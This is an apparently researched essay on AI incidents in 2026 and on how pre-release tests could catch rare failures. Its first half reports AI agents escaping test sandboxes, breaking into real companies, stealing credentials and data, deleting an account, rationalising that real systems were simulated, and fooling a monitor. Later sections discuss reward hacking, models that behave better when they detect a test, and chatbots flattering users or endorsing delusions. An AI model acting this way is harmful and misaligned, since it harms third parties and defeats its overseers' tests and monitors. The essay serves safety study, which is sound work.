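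OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and presented the episode as a success for iterative deployment. That was fair, because it had started small, watched closely and stopped when something went wrong. But it had not taken the same care with ExploitGym. OpenAI treated employees' use of a model as a deployment that needed monitoring, but saw a hacking test as a step before deployment.

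Monitoring the test might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had a system for reading models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The system it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

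### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic found six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Someone who read 10,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 65% chance of missing all six.

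Anthropic found a seventh run in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. The seven runs make up four cases, all in tests that the same outside company, Irregular, had built:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, then attacked a real company with almost the same name. It did this in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
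- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. The command for doing so did not work, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

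According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations involved in the first three cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a model behaving in ways its developers didn't intend. The company argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, a research model, had stopped unprompted.

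Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thought the models were partly at fault, and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic's researchers replayed the runs from particular points and changed the evidence the model saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted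 evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but had assumed that it was allowed to attack it. The replays showed which kind of evidence made a difference:

| Evidence added to the run | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
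| A forceful instruction in the prompt forbidding access | 0% |

The most hopeful part of the July account was that the research model had stopped. In replays from that moment, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, and Anthropic conceded that the good outcome might have been luck.

Anthropic's September explanation is more credible than its July one, partly because it rests on experiments and partly because it is less convenient for the company. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed a faulty set-up that it could repair, but in September it also blamed models that it sells. It published the July explanation within a week of finding the incidents, which was good for openness but left little time for analysis.

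### Poor security or badly behaved models?

McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, takes a view closer to Anthropic's first one in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. McKerchar regards the break-in at Hugging Face as more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. In McKerchar's view, the security practices of the past thirty years still decide how such an incident ends, and Anthropic's cases show the same thing.

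Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out of sandboxes that the company had meant to be secure, so the safety of a test also depends on how hard the model tries to escape. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

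Training can also affect whether a model attacks. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models in it, none of which attacked. It then tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating, and this model attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic had made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The result supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding small cheats in training can lead to much worse behaviour later, but it can't show how much such rewards contributed to the real attack.

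### What earlier safety reports had said

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a major model. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of what went wrong in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps such as searching a computer for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

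Anthropic had also acted on related signs during training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including faults that let a model cheat. Mythos Preview was still in training in February, so its system card was published too late to warn anyone about the January incident.

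OpenAI had known about reward hacking for a decade. Its own example is a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but instead went in circles to collect points. Before its Hugging Face investigation, METR had published a report documenting dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

Both companies knew that models sometimes cheated or overstepped their instructions, but not how far they would go. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that could not be solved by permitted means and that gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real.

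Anthropic built such a test within about seven weeks of discovering the incidents, so it was feasible. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably too high, because the program running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly identify the setting as a simulation. But at a rate anywhere near 82%, a few dozen runs would have revealed the problem.

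Anthropic, then, missed the lesson mainly because it had not looked for it. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test would also have helped, and this simpler check requires no understanding of how a model reasons.

### The Medicare breach and California's lawsuit

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". People whose systems an agent has entered may depend on the developer to tell them, whereas a chatbot's users can see a bad answer and complain.

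By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The number doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is, because it depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched and what it chose to publish. But the cases show that the attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated lapse.

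California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI's own documents contain arguments both for and against the view that the incidents were unexpected. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent models faced impossible tasks and influenced each other through messages. The agents also used previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had predicted in December that its models might find such flaws, and by late May some of its staff knew that supposedly isolated agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet.

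Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events, but it was much easier to predict that agents with unauthorised internet access might do damage.

The two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August also differ in a way that could matter in court. In the blog post, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it said only that they "could have".

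### What the two companies changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all use of the model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused training partly because of the break-in and partly because of early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

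OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. This takes about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, after the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop, so that an agent with an impossible problem has an acceptable option.

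Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It has since added a program that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved and that the environment is sealed.

One of Anthropic's new rules is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone mistakenly leaves the model connected, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as imaginary, whereas the first still instructs it to stay offline.

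Both companies rely partly on monitors. Anthropic found that one of its own would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated, though its newer blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. This finding is a warning for OpenAI, which now depends heavily on reading its models' reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were open about what they were doing, but a future model might first convince itself that it is doing nothing wrong.

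The clearest change at OpenAI came on 28 September, when it held back the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved in alignment tests. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In April 2025, by contrast, the company had released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' misgivings.

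OpenAI had other reasons to appear cautious. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure to take more responsibility for their models. But shelving a model is expensive, so the decision probably reflects a real change of view. Outsiders can't judge how strict the company's standard is without knowing which tests the model failed and by how much. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

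OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's revised position. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Before July, it monitored most of its employees' coding agents but relied on the sandbox alone to contain the ExploitGym runs.

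Outsiders have confirmed much more about what OpenAI's agents did than about whether its remedies work. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI and saw about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the planned repairs, and did not see the company's own report before it came out. OpenAI's own tests are therefore the basis for the claims that ChatGPT's usual set-up makes such behaviour 100 times rarer and that monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early.

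Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its reading of that case. It has also agreed to a broader investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

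## What tests before release could have shown

Developers often discover a fault after release because it is rare, and real users give it far more chances to appear than a test does. But a bigger test helps only if it resembles real use, and it may not help at all if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

### How much a clean test proves

If a test of *n* trials finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. This is known as the *rule of three*. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

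| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would allow in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A developer therefore needs about three million conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. It may need more, because trials are rarely independent. If failures depend mainly on who the user is, 10,000 messages from 100 people are closer to 100 trials than to 10,000. The rule also doesn't cover conditions that the test left out. GPT-4o's perfect score on OpenAI's self-harm requests put no upper limit on how often the model would fail after weeks of conversation.

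A test can also miss harm to the people who take part in it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 7 people in an A/B test of 10,000, compared with 560,000 among all 800 million users. Seven people would hardly change the average thumbs-up rating, especially if some of them liked what the chatbot was telling them.

Even a developer that could identify all seven cases would learn little about whether a new version had made things worse. Suppose 10,000 people use each version, and the developer counts 7 cases with the old one and 14 with the new. Chance alone would split 21 cases between two equal groups at least this unevenly about 19% of the time. The developer would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million in each, though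 such an increase would affect 56,000 more people a week among 800 million users. OpenAI has enough users for a trial of that size, but the trial would expose millions of people to the new version.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each reply was bad. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test was too small to show. Their method has five steps:

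1. Collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, of the kind that people will send after release.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability *p* that the reply will show the unwanted behaviour. The tester can generate many replies and count the bad ones, or, more cheaply, calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful reply.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
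4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line. For a release that will receive 100,000 prompts, find the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. A simplified example with invented numbers draws the line through two points instead of ten. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a bad reply. The tenth worst, which represents the worst one might expect among 100 prompts, has a 1 in a million chance.

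| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad reply to the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who read one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failure. The forecast suggests that among a million prompts, someone will find one that causes a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

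Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on computer-generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. An underestimate gives a developer false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

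The forecasts assume that prompts after release will resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when attackers change their approach after each refusal or when a new ability attracts new kinds of users. Jones and colleagues also forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and a popular chatbot would require extrapolating much further. The method suits harms that a single reply can do, such as giving away a working recipe for a poison, but it can't find a behaviour that nobody has defined.

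### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's replay method has a new model write the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations, so testers don't have to guess what people will type. Williams and colleagues use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and grading models to count the known kinds. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations to see how well the earlier counts predicted its behaviour.

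OpenAI checked the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. In 13 comparisons across the four releases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

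But replay was not clearly more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, though it did better where the rate had changed a lot. Its worst error was for using the browser as a calculator, which replay would have revealed in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

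Replay is also poor at finding very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers also can't see how the rest of the conversation would have gone, because the new model writes only one reply.

OpenAI first tried replay before a release in March 2026, with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies before other safeguards act. Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but using it raises the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

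Agents are harder to replay because their commands change files and websites. Running an unreleased agent on the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the result of each command. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code, past results and read-only access to some services. A third model, shown one real and one simulated session, did no better than chance at picking the real one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

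#### Chats that had already done harm

Replay can also test how a model behaves late in a long conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 18 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers took 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long, and had newer models answer each of the user's messages. Another model checked the answers for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt.

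GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, in 15.6% of cases. This was much better than GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies and had a rate of 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. The rate for the chatbots in the original chats was 86.2%, but comparing GPT-5.4 with them exaggerates the improvement, because Moore and colleagues had picked the excerpts for their bad replies. The rates are also imperfect measures, since the model that judged the replies matched human judgements only 77.9% of the time.

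Nobody could have run this exact test before the harm occurred, because it requires transcripts from people a chatbot had already harmed. But GPT-4o did worse on the same measure than GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which scored 32.3%. OpenAI had records of long conversations between users and GPT-4 Turbo, and might have noticed the decline in 2024 if it had replayed them with GPT-4o.

### Simulated users and automated audits

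In a replay, no user replies to the chatbot, but developers can continue the conversation by having a second model play the user. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a test with 30 invented characters, each of whom talks to a chatbot for 16 turns. The character starts calm, becomes mildly and then moderately distressed, and spends the last four turns in a phase that also involves harm. In some conversations, the character also holds a delusion. The researchers can change how long each phase lasts to check whether a chatbot responds worse to a slow decline than to a sudden one.

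OpenAI introduced similar tests shortly before it released GPT-5.3 Instant in early 2026. In these tests, simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and try to draw out bad replies. The tests grade every reply, whereas earlier ones graded only the last. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 did better than previous models on all of these tests.

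When a second model plays the user in a test, the results depend on how well it imitates a person. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health test, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers instructed them to write more like their characters and to leave if the chatbot was no longer useful, and many then left in apparent frustration. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to make 30 simulated users, but cautions that they are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

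Simulated users are therefore best at repeating patterns that clinicians already recognise. They may miss something new, such as a recruiter with no history of delusions who comes to believe that he has broken the internet's security. A sixteen-turn test is also much shorter than Allan Brooks's million-word conversation, though it would have been long enough to reveal Bing Chat's misbehaviour, which began after about 15 questions.

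Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, uses one model to invent a situation, write the instructions and any computer files it needs, and talk to the model under test. Another model scores the result. A developer can try many situations without hiring a person to act out each one. Anthropic acknowledges that the invented material often contains clues from which a capable model can detect that it is being tested.

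Testers can also build an audit around a known failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authority to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% rate suggests that a small test of this kind could have revealed the problem before July. Astra's result is encouraging, but if OpenAI had used 300 runs, for example, the true rate could still be 1%. OpenAI also warns in its system card that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

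### Volunteers and staged release

Real people can reveal unexpected problems that simulated users can't. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to consult volunteers. Such volunteers would probably have caught the update's flattery, because vocal users complained about it within days. Most people in an A/B test, by contrast, just give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or no feedback at all.

Dependence develops slowly, so testing for it would have required volunteers to use the same model for months. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a three-month trial of one update would have ended after OpenAI had replaced it. The company could instead have followed the same people through several updates, which would have shown how the product affected them over time but not which version was responsible. It would also have had to recruit people who don't normally volunteer to test software,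 including some who are lonely or ill.

Staged release can limit how many people a rare harm reaches. If a new model seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 users, the first 10,000 users would probably include no cases, the first million about 10, and the first 100 million about 1,000. A developer that recognised the harm among the first million users and stopped expanding the release would spare about 990 people.

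The length of each stage matters as well as the number of people in it. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra even inside the company at first, and used what it learned to design the safeguards for release. At release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. A few days may be enough to notice an agent leaving its sandbox or a chatbot praising everyone, but not to notice a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot.

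### Questions nobody had asked

Google tested AI Overviews in several of these ways before releasing it to everyone in the United States in May 2024. The feature puts an answer written by a language model above the search results. Gizmodo reported that Google had tested it for months. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors that followed, lists red teaming, tests on samples of typical queries, and a trial on a share of real searches.

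Soon after the release, people shared screenshots of absurd answers. One answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" repeated a joke as fact, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google explained that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and that few websites discussed it seriously. Its software had found a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

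A random sample of past searches, however large, can't include a question that nobody has asked, and neither can a replay of old searches. The release also changed what people searched for, because some began typing nonsense to provoke more mistakes. Others faked screenshots, including ones with dangerous advice about depression and smoking during pregnancy, so the number of screenshots in circulation was a poor guide to how often the feature failed.

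Google wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". That is a fair explanation for missing the question about rocks, but less so for missing the general weakness. Google already knew that some topics have little reliable material online, which it calls a "data void", and that the web is full of jokes. A few testers told to ask silly questions would have had a good chance of finding an answer based on satire. This part of the lesson was probably *not sought*, although Google's red team may have tried such questions and been unlucky.

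Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, which would no longer get an overview, and it restricted the use of satire and forum posts. These changes should also work for absurd questions nobody has thought of yet. Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That rate would still allow about 140 violations in a billion such queries, and it doesn't count answers that were wrong but broke no policy.

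### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of about 1%, and running more tests will only make them more confident in that wrong figure.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They used 746 transcripts from both and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks,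 but they used different transcripts and questions, so the scores from the two studies can't be compared directly.

These scores show what models can do when someone asks them, not what they think about unprompted. Researchers try to measure the second by reading the models' written reasoning:

- Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, went from mentioning tests in 20% of cases to 80% over the course of training.
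- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one experimental model. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.
- Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% of runs on tests for scheming, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.
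- Forkast reported in 2026 that Apollo Research had found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length.

The figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. They may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If a future model mentions tests less often, it could be noticing them less often, or noticing them just as often but writing about it less.

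There is some evidence that models act on this awareness. Hobbhahn reports that removing it made models do more covert harm, and adding it made them do less. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a possible remedy, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as if in real use. They demonstrated this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, so the method may work less well on a model that learned to do so by itself. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, also suggests making tests more realistic and limiting what models learn about tests in training.

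Believing it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may act recklessly because it expects no consequences. Anthropic's agents, for example, explained away signs that the companies they were attacking were real. Even when testers know that a model recognised the test, they can't tell which way to adjust the result.

This is less of a problem for replay. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. But those conversations were GPT-5.2's own, whereas before a release the earlier replies always come from another model. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated Claude's conversations as more realistic than those of GPT or Gemini models, and that the difference remained after they regenerated the last nine messages. The older model's style could therefore affect how realistic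 a replay seems. The effect is probably small when OpenAI replays conversations from its own previous model, but could be larger when outsiders test one company's model on another's conversations.

### Which test suits which failure

The number of trials a developer needs depends mostly on how common the fault is. Suppose a new model flatters users in 10% of its replies and the old one did so in 5%. A replay with about 430 replies from each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that the grader could recognise flattery. OpenAI could have afforded that many times over in April 2025. The table applies the same sort of reasoning to other failures:

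| Failure | Would probably have revealed it | Would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tay repeated racist abuse | Hostile testers using a private copy | Friendly conversations, in any number |
| Bing Chat turned hostile in long sessions | Simulated or paid users who argue for 20 turns | Single search questions |
| GPT-4o flattered its users | Replay with a sycophancy grader, or volunteers who write comments | An A/B test based on ratings |
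| ChatGPT reinforced delusions | Replay of long conversations, or simulated users over hundreds of turns | An A/B test of 10,000 people |
| AI Overviews took satire seriously | Testers who ask absurd questions | A sample of typical searches |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Impossible tasks on a sealed network, with someone reading the agents' messages | Replay of employees' ordinary coding sessions |
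| Publishers made angrier posts for Facebook's ranking | A launch in one country | An A/B test on a small share of readers |

Some of these tests are recent. Microsoft could not have used a language model to argue with Bing Chat thousands of times as cheaply as a developer can now, and replay needs a good automated grader. But before release, a person could have argued with Bing Chat or asked a search engine about eating rocks.

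Replay and simulated users are most useful for finding faults in how a model answers one person. Neither would have shown Twitter how Gamergate would use the retweet button, because the harassment depended on thousands of people watching what worked and joining in. A simulation could include thousands of artificial users, but its designers would first have to think that users might organise against someone.

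## Why warnings that existed did not change the decision to release

Better tests would not have prevented every bad release, because some developers already had evidence of the fault and went ahead. This table compares what people knew before each release or, in Facebook's case, while the company could still have changed its ranking:

| Case | Signal | Who held it | Form | Weighed against | Explanation |
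|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 1966 | Users probably confided in it | Weizenbaum | Anecdotes | The program's success at seeming to understand | Not sought, perhaps not heeded |
| Retweet button, 2009 | Tweets that users already passed on by hand | Twitter | Posts nobody had studied | Hopes for emergencies and unheard voices | Not sought, partly unobtainable |
| Tay, 2016 | None that Microsoft reported | Nobody | None | XiaoIce's good record in China | Not sought |
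| Facebook's ranking, from 2018 | Worse feeds and angrier posts | Data scientists, publishers, parties | Surveys, memos, complaints | Comments and daily users | Not heeded; before launch, not sought |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Email spam already sold pills | Anyone with an inbox | Common knowledge | Research that pointed to propaganda | Partly not sought, partly unobtainable |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | A precursor insulted a user | Support staff | Forum post | Apparently nothing, as it went no further | Not heeded, also not sought |
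| AI Overviews, 2024 | The web has jokes and data voids | Google | General knowledge | Months of testing | Probably not sought |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model felt "off" | Expert testers | Impressions | User ratings and offline scores | Not heeded, partly not sought |
| ChatGPT and users in distress, 2025 | Replika users' dependence; Bing's long chats | OpenAI staff | Memos, small tests | Good scores on short exchanges | Not sought |
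| Character.AI, to 2025 | Replika users' dependence | Anyone | Public posts | Unknown | Not sought or not heeded |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | Agents swapped messages and got online | Internal teams | Incident findings | Continuing the test | Not heeded |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Milder recklessness in earlier models | Anthropic | System cards | Audits that suggested nothing worse | Not sought |

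### Numbers against impressions

OpenAI had to weigh numbers against a feeling when it decided to launch the GPT-4o update. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on choices of this kind, with more than 23,000 people. In one, 1,000 people chose between a hotel with better ratings and a hotel with a lower price. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. People chose the better-rated hotel 51.6% of the time when the ratings were numbers and 33.0% of the time when the prices were.

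The researchers think numbers have this effect because they are easier to compare. The effect shrank when the numbers were made harder to process, and it was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, as most people who run a software product presumably do. In a related experiment, presenting an attribute as a number did not make participants consider it more important, so the numbers seem to have swayed them without changing their minds about what mattered.

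The hotel experiment suggests that the testers would have had more influence if they had expressed the same doubt as a number. OpenAI could have shown ten of them pairs of answers, without saying which model wrote which, and asked each tester which model flattered more. If the two models were equally flattering, the chance of all ten picking the new one would be about 1 in 1,000. The experiment can't show that OpenAI's decision was irrational, because the A/B test and the testers' impressions came from different people judging different things, whereas five stars and "5.0" carry the same information.

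OpenAI had not always relied so heavily on metrics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was controversial when the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Until then, researchers had cared more about whether a demonstration impressed people. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful, which is often true, though they also return to one that flatters them.

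Facebook's case shows that having a measurement is not enough to change a decision. Its data scientists had survey results, but nobody's target depended on what the surveys measured.

### The Challenger launch

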